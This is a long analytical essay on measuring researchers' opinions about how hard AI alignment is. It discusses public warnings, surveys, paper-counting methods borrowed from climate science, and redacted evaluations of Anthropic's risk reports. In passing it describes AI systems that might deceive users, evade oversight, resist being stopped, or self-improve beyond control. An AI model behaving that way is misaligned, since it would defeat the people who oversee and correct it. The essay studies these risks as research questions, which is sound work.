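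Hubinger came much closer to addressing how hard alignment is. Besides giving his figure of more than 10%, he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on course to solve the problem. Because he leads this work, his statement is strong evidence about its current state. He did not predict failure, however, and Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the current risks low.

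Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He also thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Jordan News, 2026, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*). Chivers's headline mentions extinction, but people could survive a loss of control, and Christiano wrote only that "most people could die".

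*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives the highest of these figures, 50%, with the most caveats. Irving says the number is not meant to be precise. He chose it because several basic debates about the future and safety of AI remain open, and he wants a pause now because he doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. A list of famous people's estimates would not distinguish a 50% that expresses ignorance, like his, from one based on a record of similar cases.

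These numbers shocked the public, but they are fairly ordinary among safety specialists. In the February 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%. Hubinger's minimum is a little below that range, and Irving's figure is at the top of it. The comparison is rough because the survey covered extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, while Hubinger put the chance of extinction alone at 10% or more within ten years, a more alarming forecast for the near future. The two figures add little to what the survey showed about specialists, and they aren't evidence of what other researchers think.

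### Sceptical replies

Some of the best-informed critics reject the warnings for reasons that have little in common. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and called for urgent work on controlling systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He also argues that engineers will build goals and guardrails into advanced systems as they develop them, and that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate.

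His first point is about timing. AI systems have since made discoveries in research mathematics, so the comparison with a cat now has to be based on other abilities, such as understanding the physical world. The other two points are about alignment. If ordinary engineering is enough to make AI safe, the problem is no harder than many others. However, Stuart Russell's argument does not require an AI system to want to dominate, because money and influence are useful for almost any task. The disagreement is about whether engineers can specify goals and limits well enough that a capable system has no reason to work around them.

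Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote the essay on the unreliability of existential risk probabilities, think nobody has grounds for any P(doom) figure, low or high. A survey that required a number from them would get either no answer or one they don't believe. They also expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Irving that the probabilities are not precise. Irving thinks that so much uncertainty about so great a danger is a reason to pause, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base restrictive policies on guesses. Better forecasts would not fully resolve the disagreement, because it is partly about who has to prove their case before development continues.

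Other critics deny that the feared systems are on the way. The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put the chance of extinction at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading for the leap in capability that the warnings describe. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This single anecdote is a reminder that working inside a company doesn't make someone's forecast reliable. Perry Metzger went further in The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade* (2026). He called the threats "implausible" and the people who describe them "nuts", and said that the scenarios don't withstand examination, but his quoted remarks give no argument that a reader could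 check.

#### The charge of marketing

Many critics looked at motives instead. Axios reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a stock market launch that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The reasoning behind the marketing charge is that saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors.

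Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That is a good answer, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works there. Even so, the simplest explanation is that Hubinger believes what he said. Telling investors that his employer has no plan for its central safety problem is unlikely to help sell shares, and he had already published a long essay with a similar message in 2025.

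Interests can also influence which true things people choose to say. Executives who believe that AI is dangerous may still find it convenient to talk about future superintelligence rather than present harms. The same caution applies to Metzger, on the other side, who chairs a group that campaigns for limits on AI regulation. Such motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't change how strong either side's arguments are.

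### How news selection favors strong statements

The number of views a public warning gets does not measure its strength as evidence. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's 2024 resignation post had 6.1 million, although its message was nearly identical and Leike was much more senior than Coxon. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", had about one million.

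Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen in September because many people had turned against data centers that year. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of a warning's audience is not evidence of whether the warning is right or how many researchers agree with it.

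Selection begins before a warning spreads, because researchers who quit in alarm make news and those who think alignment is going fairly well and stay in their jobs don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 are alarmed. If five of the 50 resign publicly over several years and nobody else says anything, newspapers will have reported five opinions, all of them alarmed, even though 95% of the staff are calm. The same five resignations could come from a company where 900 are alarmed and nearly all of them stay, so counting public warnings can't distinguish between the two companies.

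Old warnings also stay in circulation after people's opinions have developed. A list of famous resignations would include Leike's from 2024, but it would not show that he now works on alignment at Anthropic and has written that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

Press coverage can also favor extreme estimates. The first estimate of the odds in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is from Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts them at 99% or more. The highest of the 59 answers in the February survey was 95%.

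Headlines then change the claims. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) implied that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted slower development, when they had asked for the means to slow it later if necessary. Some changes make a claim less alarming. Maxwell's headline turned Hubinger's "more than 10%" into 10%, and the summary under it added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is missing from the post as The Next Web quotes it. With that condition, the figure would apply only if safety efforts fall short, and Hubinger's overall estimate could be much lower.

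A week after Coxon resigned, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on the industry's "growing alarm". Alarm may well have grown, but showing that would require measuring it among comparable people at two different times. A burst of posts in one week could equally mean that people who had been worried for years finally found an audience.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Expert reports are meant to avoid these problems by covering the range of opinion instead of only the views of the most vocal people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* belongs to a series that world leaders requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. A team of more than 30 people, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, wrote it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

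The team sent early drafts to specialists in each subject. It then combined the drafts and sent the result to three sets of reviewers: a panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The team used the comments it thought appropriate and kept full control of the text. It made no policy recommendations.

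The senior advisers held very different views. They included Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its questions. Kapoor was in the writing group, so the sceptics' views are unlikely to have been ignored. But the report is not a joint declaration. Nobody voted on its sentences, and according to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers, the advisers or the governments involved. A newspaper would be wrong to introduce a quotation from it with "100 experts say", because the experts' role was to advise and comment.

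Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, because they think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it could be, and some find even human extinction plausible. Experts who think loss of control deserves attention can still think it will probably never happen.

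Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three things:

- **Capabilities:** whether AI systems will become able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop them.
- **Propensity:** whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes.
- **Deployment:** whether people will give them access to important systems and permission to act there.

Only propensity is mainly about alignment. An expert who expects companies to keep AI away from power grids and banks may dismiss the risk of losing control without having a view on how hard alignment is. This breakdown is more informative than a single P(doom), and a survey could ask about each part separately.

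The writers call alignment an open scientific problem and say it is unclear whether present research will be enough as systems become more capable. They also judge the evidence too limited to say whether today's warning signs will develop into a real danger of losing control. Both pessimists and optimists could accept these statements, which is probably why they passed so many reviewers. Unlike news coverage, which tends to promote strong claims, this kind of review tends to remove them because it favors statements that few people object to.

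It is also slow. The writers used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. In September 2026, Bengio (2026) wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* that recent cybersecurity incidents had given "a real-world preview" of loss of control. The incidents may have changed his mind, or he may have been freer to speak as an individual than as chair.

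The report's greatest weakness as a measure of opinion is that it doesn't count how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean 5% of the field or 60%. The report cites six works for the view that outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. Those citations show that researchers have published both views, but not that 60% of researchers hold the first.

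## What published papers can show about opinion

Counting papers doesn't require researchers to answer a survey or sign a petition, and it can include everyone who has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited only ten works on whether AI could cause an outcome as bad as extinction, but a team could review thousands. Climate researchers have counted papers to measure agreement on human-caused global warming, and their figure of 97% is an obvious model for anyone who wants a single number for AI. But their method relies on features of climate science that alignment research mostly lacks.

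### How climate researchers counted papers

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes checked whether official statements about climate change were hiding dissent among scientists. She sorted 928 journal abstracts published from 1993 to 2003 by whether they accepted that human activity is warming the planet. By her count, 75% did, explicitly or implicitly. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the 928 disagreed. Her search term was "global climate change", not "climate change" as her essay first stated, according to a correction in *Science*, *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005).

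Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, used a much larger sample and a more detailed procedure:

1. They searched a database of journals for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". After removing papers that were off topic, had no abstract or had not gone through peer review, they had 11,944.
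2. Volunteers rated the abstracts without seeing the authors' names. Two people rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, from an explicit statement that humans are the main cause to an explicit statement that they cause less than half of the warming.
3. The two raters disagreed about endorsement in 33% of cases. After they had compared their reasons they still disagreed in 16%, and a third person decided those.
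4. The team reread 1,000 of the abstracts rated as taking no position, to find any that called the cause uncertain, and scaled up the result.
5. They emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers, using the full text and the same scale. They got 1,200 replies.

The abstracts gave this result:

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts | Share of those with a position |
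|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | Left out |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Calls the cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The famous 97% is 3,896 divided by 4,014, the number of abstracts that took a position. The calculation excludes the other two thirds of the abstracts, which took no position.

Authors' ratings of 2,142 of their own papers help to show whether it is fair to leave out so many papers. The volunteers had found no clear position in 62.5% of the abstracts, but the authors said this of only 35.5% of the papers. The authors rated more than half of the papers whose abstracts had no clear position as endorsing human-caused warming. Among the papers that the authors said took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming. Many abstracts therefore stated no position because they were brief, not because the authors had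 doubts. However, only 14% of the authors replied, so this check has the same weakness as a survey with a low response rate.

Coding rules greatly affected the result even for this question. Oreskes counted 75% of papers as endorsing human-caused warming, but when Cook and colleagues rated nearly the same set, they counted 28%. Oreskes had assumed that a paper about the effects of climate change, or about ways to limit it, accepts that humans are causing it. Neither Oreskes nor Cook and colleagues found any papers that rejected human-caused warming, so they disagreed only about how to classify papers that don't discuss the cause.

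### Tol's objections and the reply

The economist Richard Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, objected to almost every step. He found that dropping "global" from the search term "global climate change" raised the number of papers from 13,458 to 53,359, so the sample had missed about three quarters of the literature. He could not tell in which direction this had biased the result. He also pointed out that twelve volunteers had rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each and may have been tired. He estimated from the rate of disagreement that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong, and that correcting them would lower the consensus to 91%.

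His most interesting objection was about relevance. Most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or about policy, and an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what is warming the planet. Agreement was also higher in those papers:

| Subject of the paper | Share endorsing, of those with a position |
|---|---|
| Effects of climate change | 99.4% |
| Reducing emissions | 98.6% |
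| Past climates | 94.4% |
| Methods | 92.8% |

Tol nevertheless had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. He was attacking the measurement, not the conclusion.

*Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) traced the 91% to a mistake in arithmetic. Tol had assumed that corrections would move abstracts up and down the scale in the same way in every category. Because nearly 8,000 abstracts took no position, his assumption turned about 300 of them into rejections that no rater had found. When raters had disagreed about an abstract that took no position, it ended up as a rejection only 1.8% of the time. With the observed pattern of corrections, the consensus stays within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

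This refutes the 91% figure. The short reply doesn't address the objection about relevance, but that objection matters little here because even among papers on methods and past climates, more than 90% of those that took a position endorsed a human cause. Cook and colleagues note that surveys of climate experts gave a similar figure. Tol still wanted to know whether some raters had been systematically more generous than others. His later *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) suggests that resolving such points would make the study "our best estimate of the consensus".

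### Why the method transfers badly to alignment

The climate raters were looking for one claim about the cause of warming that scientists had already measured. Alignment difficulty is mostly a forecast about systems that nobody has built, but a typical alignment paper tests a method on a present model. A paper might report a method that cuts the rate at which a model deceives its users from 20% to 4%. An optimistic rater would see a simple fix that removed four fifths of the problem, while a pessimistic rater would worry that 4% remains and that the test missed the most skillful deception. Hubinger and Leike read real results of this sort in roughly these two ways. The researchers who write such a paper may have no opinion about superintelligence, and if they do have one, they have no reason to put it in an abstract about a training method.

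Counting implicit endorsements makes things worse. A paper about cutting emissions presumes that emissions warm the planet, so raters could reasonably code it as agreement. Under the same rule, every paper proposing an alignment method would count as support, but only for the claim that alignment is important. A researcher can propose a method without believing that alignment is especially hard or that the method will come too late.

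Silence about alignment is also harder to interpret than silence about climate change. In the climate papers, the share of abstracts with no position grew by about 0.9 percentage points a year, which fits the idea that scientists stop restating what everyone accepts, just as geologists rarely write that they believe in plate tectonics. But surveys have found no such consensus on the difficulty of alignment. An author may not mention it because she finds the danger obvious, because she finds it absurd, or because her paper is about something else, such as image compression.

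Pooling alignment papers over many years would also be misleading. Cook and colleagues' question kept roughly the same meaning from 1991 to 2011, but alignment papers from 2016 to 2026 would mix opinions about game-playing programs with opinions about systems that do mathematical research. Some authors will also have changed their minds since publishing.

### Coding one abstract

Raters could quickly diverge on a paper like *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026). The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who had led the AAAI chapter on ethics and safety with Stuart Russell, wrote it in November 2026. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. In the abstract, he writes that AI companies are starting to pursue this and that many of the people involved have concerns. He argues that "we do not even have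 clear frameworks" for thinking about the likely outcomes, and introduces a short game-theoretic analysis of whether to go ahead when a rival faces the same choice.

Two careful raters could code it like this:

| Claim | Cautious rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | No position, since he only reports other people's concerns | Endorses it, since nobody would write this about a trivial problem |
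| Relative difficulty | No position | No position |
| Lateness | No position, since the abstract never mentions alignment | Endorses it implicitly, since companies are starting before anyone has a framework |
| Catastrophe | No position | Uncertain, since he says nobody can yet think clearly about the outcomes |

A third rater might choose "uncertain" for lateness too, reasoning that someone without a framework can't know whether a solution will come in time. All three raters would have read the same few sentences correctly, but under the rules of the climate study their choices would affect the result differently. An endorsement raises the percentage, "uncertain" counts as a position and so lowers it, and "no position" excludes the paper from the calculation.

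The full text settles some of this. Conitzer calls relying on automated alignment research, the plan that Leike favors, a "Hail Mary" approach. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people do, and he doubts that they can do it well without understanding what they are trying to prevent. He concludes that without understanding the risks, nobody can assert that self-improvement is safe. A rater who had read this would be much more likely to code the paper as accepting the lateness claim. Abstracts of climate papers likewise left out their authors' positions.

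But the full text brings new difficulties, because some of the gloomiest opinions in it are not the author's own. Conitzer describes an event in October 2026 where a working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others' suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people had different scenarios in mind.

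A rater looking for the author's own estimate of the risk would find three numbers, none of which is an estimate. In his game, a side that starts the process gains 1, and each start does expected damage *r* to both sides. If both start and the damage adds up, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*:

| Damage *r* | Result for each if both start | What each side does |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1/2 | Starts, and both gain |
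| 3/4 | −1/2 | Starts anyway, though both would be better off if neither did |
| 3/2 | −2 | Doesn't start, since starting costs it more than it gains |

Conitzer says most people at the event would put *r* well above 3/2. He uses the values to show how the choice depends on the risk, so a rater who coded any of them as his opinion would be wrong.

A study that searched titles and abstracts for "AI alignment" would have missed the paper, because the word "alignment" appears in neither. Requiring the word "global" kept most climate papers out of the climate study in much the same way.

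### How the denominator changes the answer

Even if all raters agreed, someone would still have to decide what to divide by. Take 1,000 hypothetical AI papers, of which 900 say nothing about how hard alignment is, 80 call it hard and 20 deny that it is:

| Denominator | Papers | Call it hard | Deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that take a position | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| All papers | 1,000 | 8% | 2% |

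If only the papers that state a position are counted, support for the claim meets a 75% threshold for consensus, but fewer than one in ten of all the papers support it. Both figures describe the papers correctly, but neither measures what the authors think, because that also depends on the views of the people who wrote the 900 papers that state no position.

If each paper stands for one researcher, the total changes with the opinions of the silent authors like this:

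| Silent authors who think alignment is hard | All authors who think so |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 57% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% |
| All | 98% |

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 57% of conference authors called Russell's problem harder than other problems in AI. If the silent authors held the same views, the overall result would be 59%. That figure would come almost entirely from the survey, since the 100 papers with a position would move it by only two points. Reporting 80% assumes that silent authors think like those who stated a position. Cook and colleagues could partly test that assumption by writing to authors. An AI team could do so too, but it would then be running a survey.

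The share of papers that support a claim can also differ from the share of researchers who do. If ten researchers wrote all 80 of the papers that call alignment hard, and 20 other people each wrote one of the papers that deny it, then 80% of the papers with a position support the claim but only a third of the people do. Cook and colleagues counted both papers and authors. The choice made little difference in their case, since 98.4% of the authors with a position endorsed human-caused warming.

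### Which opinions reach the literature

The 80 to 20 split would itself be a biased sample of opinion, because few researchers spend months on a paper about a problem they consider unreal. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy usually works on something else, such as speech recognition. Tol suspected the same effect in climate science, since people who accept that humans cause climate change are more likely to study its effects or the policies against it. Agreement was four to seven points higher in papers on those two subjects than in papers on methods and past climates, which is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't prove it. The gap could be much larger in AI, where sceptics have many other subjects to choose from. Some sceptics do have a reason to write about the problem, since a good refutation of a popular worry attracts attention, but there are probably too few of them to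 cancel the effect.

Authors also have to persuade reviewers that their subject matters. Tol notes that academics customarily accept the consensus on points peripheral to their own work, and that a paper on climate policy is harder to publish if it argues that the climate isn't changing. AI papers have similar conventions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, open their abstract by calling work on aligned systems "increasingly urgent". They study who writes papers with whom and present no evidence on how urgent or difficult alignment is. They may well mean it, but a rater would have to code the abstract as endorsing the importance claim, and thousands of papers open with a similar sentence.

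Much of the argument about alignment is never published as a paper. Hubinger and Leike set out their disagreement in online essays. Of the thirteen references in Conitzer's paper, six are to news or magazine articles, a newsletter or a company's blog, and only one is to a conference paper. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR used the forum LessWrong to publish his own estimate of how much AI speeds up the work of Anthropic's researchers, and he noted that others at METR disagree. A search of journals and conference proceedings would find neither his estimate nor their disagreement.

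Adding forum posts to the sample would capture more of the disagreement among specialists but also introduce new biases. LessWrong attracts people who already take AI risk seriously, so a larger share of the views counted would probably be pessimistic. Posts also receive less checking than papers. Kwa, for example, writes that the AI model Claude had checked his mathematics but that no other person had.

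#### Evidence that companies withhold

The companies that build the most capable models have the most direct evidence about them but publish only part of it. METR's reviewers saw unpublished material when they reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and their reviews show how much such material can matter.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim.

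The next report came out in August, in a public and an internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version, and the reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

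The public and internal versions differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears on the lateness claim. Anthropic told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Its writers thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anyone who coded the public report would have recorded a firmer opinion than the company held in private.

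METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In November METR published its own study of the speed-up, and this time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and anyone worried about a race between companies might welcome it, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

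The hidden evidence is not necessarily alarming. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. METR's readers at least know that something is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings. A count of papers has a more basic problem, since a rater cannot tell from the literature when a company has run an experiment and never written it up. If company staff and academics then disagree about alignment, their papers cannot show whether the staff know something that the academics don't.

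### The size of safety research and its distance from ethics

Papers are better evidence of what researchers work on than of what they believe. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched for relevant papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "corrigibility" and "power-seeking", and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge each match. They define safety as work on keeping AI systems robust and under control, including systems more capable than today's, and ethics as work on fairness, accountability and the harm AI does now.

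| Keywords in the paper | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |
| Not relevant to either | 95,887 | 93.7% |

Even if every author of a safety paper thought alignment was extremely hard, at least 96% of the papers at these conferences would contain no opinion on how hard it is, so the hypothetical figure of 900 such papers out of 1,000 was, if anything, too low.

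The count is only a rough measure of the field's size. It omits journals, company reports and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and much alignment research appears only in company reports or preprints. It also omits the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not available yet. But the safety category includes work on making present systems robust, and the researchers who do this work may have no interest in superintelligence.

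Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of the links between authors stayed inside one of the two camps. For links involving a safety author the figure was 73.5%, and for links involving an ethics author it was 68.2%. Those percentages correspond to roughly this mixture:

| Who wrote together | Links out of 213 |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 100 |
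| Two ethics authors | 77 |
| One of each | 36 |

If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, about half of the links would have stayed inside one, so the separation is considerable.

The divide may be less complete than 83.1% suggests, however. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, and Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of them, or 51%, as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both lists. Under the study's definition of an in-camp link, the three percentages are consistent only if almost none of the counted links involve a mixed author, so the calculation must have left mixed authors out or assigned them to a side. The divide is therefore clearest among authors who use keywords from only one list. The mixed category is broad, though, since one ethics keyword among dozens of safety keywords is enough to put an author in it.

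Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, so most of this concentration is a general feature of the network, in which a few people write with many others. A better sign of a real barrier is that chains of at most five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

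#### How a divided literature can look unanimous

Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship because it is direct evidence of working together. They caution that their results do not rule out an exchange of ideas, and people can read and cite authors they would never write with. Still, researchers who attend different conferences and work with different people probably cite different papers too, which could affect their view of the field.

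Suppose two groups have each published 100 papers on whether alignment is a hard and urgent problem. In one group 90 papers conclude that it is, and in the other 10 do, so the literature as a whole is evenly split. Suppose also that nine in ten references in every paper are to the author's own group. A newcomer who starts in the first group and follows the references will find that 82% of the papers conclude that alignment is hard and urgent (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%). One who starts in the second will find that 82% conclude that it isn't. Both have read the literature honestly, but they find opposite consensuses by the 75% threshold.

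The real situation is less symmetrical, because ethics researchers seldom write that alignment is easy. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers mainly object that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Some on the other side answer that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Neither complaint is a position on how hard alignment is. A rater would therefore record most papers by ethics researchers as stating no position, and a count that excluded such papers would leave out many of the people most likely to object to its result.

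Safety researchers who judge the field by what they read could therefore overestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them. Ethics researchers who do the same could underestimate how many agree with the safety researchers.

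## Measuring what researchers think and what they think others think

Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' opinions may keep quiet about a view most of their colleagues share, or treat a premise as settled when half the field rejects it. A survey can detect such mistakes by asking respondents whether they agree with a claim and how many colleagues they expect to agree. The second answer is a second-order belief, a belief about the opinions of others.

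### The 2022 survey of language researchers

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers what they thought and what they thought others in their field believed. Their NLP Community Metasurvey covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, and ran in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. It targeted the 6,323 people with at least two recent papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and 327 of them, about 5%, answered. The team recruited mainly through Twitter and mailing lists instead of drawing a random sample. The United States was home to 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members.

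Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could lead to a disaster this century that is "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The statement they were rating sets no minimum probability and doesn't mention alignment. A government could cause such a disaster by letting badly tested software control its missiles, even if alignment were easy. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison, so the 36% probably understates serious concern about AI.

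Respondents also predicted what share of the target population would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. These were the largest gaps they discuss:

| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
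| Researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |

NLP researchers thought nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, but only about one in six did. They judged opinion on AGI much more accurately. Of those who took a side, 58% thought that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority, and researchers predicted a similar split. The discussion of the catastrophe statement doesn't mention a gap between predicted and actual opinion.

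The answer format may have exaggerated the gaps. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will tend to choose the middle range, and all four average predictions in the table lie between 47% and 65%. A person who answered 50% every time would have missed these four results by 32 points on average, and the respondents missed by 26. Respondents were also predicting the opinion of the whole target population, while the "actual" figures come from the 5% who volunteered. If those volunteers were unusual, some of the predictions may have been more accurate than they look.

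#### How the press reported the 36%

Stanford University's annual report on AI repeated the results in April 2023. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) then attributed the finding to "a third of researchers" and a "Stanford report", and later referred to "the Stanford researchers surveyed". Stanford had not run the survey, and the respondents were language researchers from many institutions. They never saw the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which the paper used as a short label.

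The article also described the 36% as "warning" of catastrophe, when they had only agreed that one was plausible. It contrasted them with experts who welcomed the technology, but most of the 36% were optimistic overall, since 23% of all respondents agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that the field's future impact would be good. Readers in April 2023 could easily have mistaken the 36% figure for a reaction to ChatGPT, which did not exist when respondents answered the survey.

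### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people who hold the majority opinion wrongly believe they are in a minority, according to *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*. In one of its examples, most Americans preferred to act with other countries in foreign policy, but many thought most of their fellow citizens wanted to act alone. The false consensus effect is roughly the reverse, in which people overestimate how many others share their view.

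In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 57% of conference authors thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. If conference authors guessed on average that only 30% of their colleagues held this view, that would be pluralistic ignorance. If they guessed 52%, they would be slightly wrong but would know that it was the majority view. Pluralistic ignorance could arise if researchers share the academic's fear of looking like "a bit of a crackpot" and stay silent, which makes their view look rarer than it is.

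Psychologists often measure the effect by subtracting a person's own rating from the rating they expect others to give. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of attitudes to paternity leave in Japan, points out a flaw in this method. Someone who answers 6 on a six-point scale and expects 4 from others gets the same score as someone who answers 3 and expects 1, although the first thinks others are in favor and the second thinks they are strongly against. Comparing predicted with actual percentages, as Michael and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

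*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* looked for pluralistic ignorance in eleven countries. In seven, people underestimated how many others think climate change is mainly human-caused, with the largest error in Brazil (12 points). In the other four they overestimated it, with the largest error in China (17 points). The direction of the error can therefore differ between groups on the same question, so a result for safety specialists may not hold for conference authors.

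The closest thing to a test on alignment difficulty is *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which reports a survey by the technology company AE Studio. About 125 alignment researchers rated statements beginning "I think", then rated the same statements as views of their community. They generally did not think research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they were more optimistic about making significant progress by then than they expected their colleagues to be. They also wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years.

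This suggests that specialists overestimate each other's pessimism, but it may not be pluralistic ignorance. Berg and colleagues describe the researchers as hopeful "or at the very least" not pessimistic, and if many were neutral, there may have been no optimistic majority to overlook. The two results on progress are also compatible, since researchers can expect significant progress without expecting a solution. Nearly all the respondents came from a post on LessWrong, so the share of specialists they represent is unknown.

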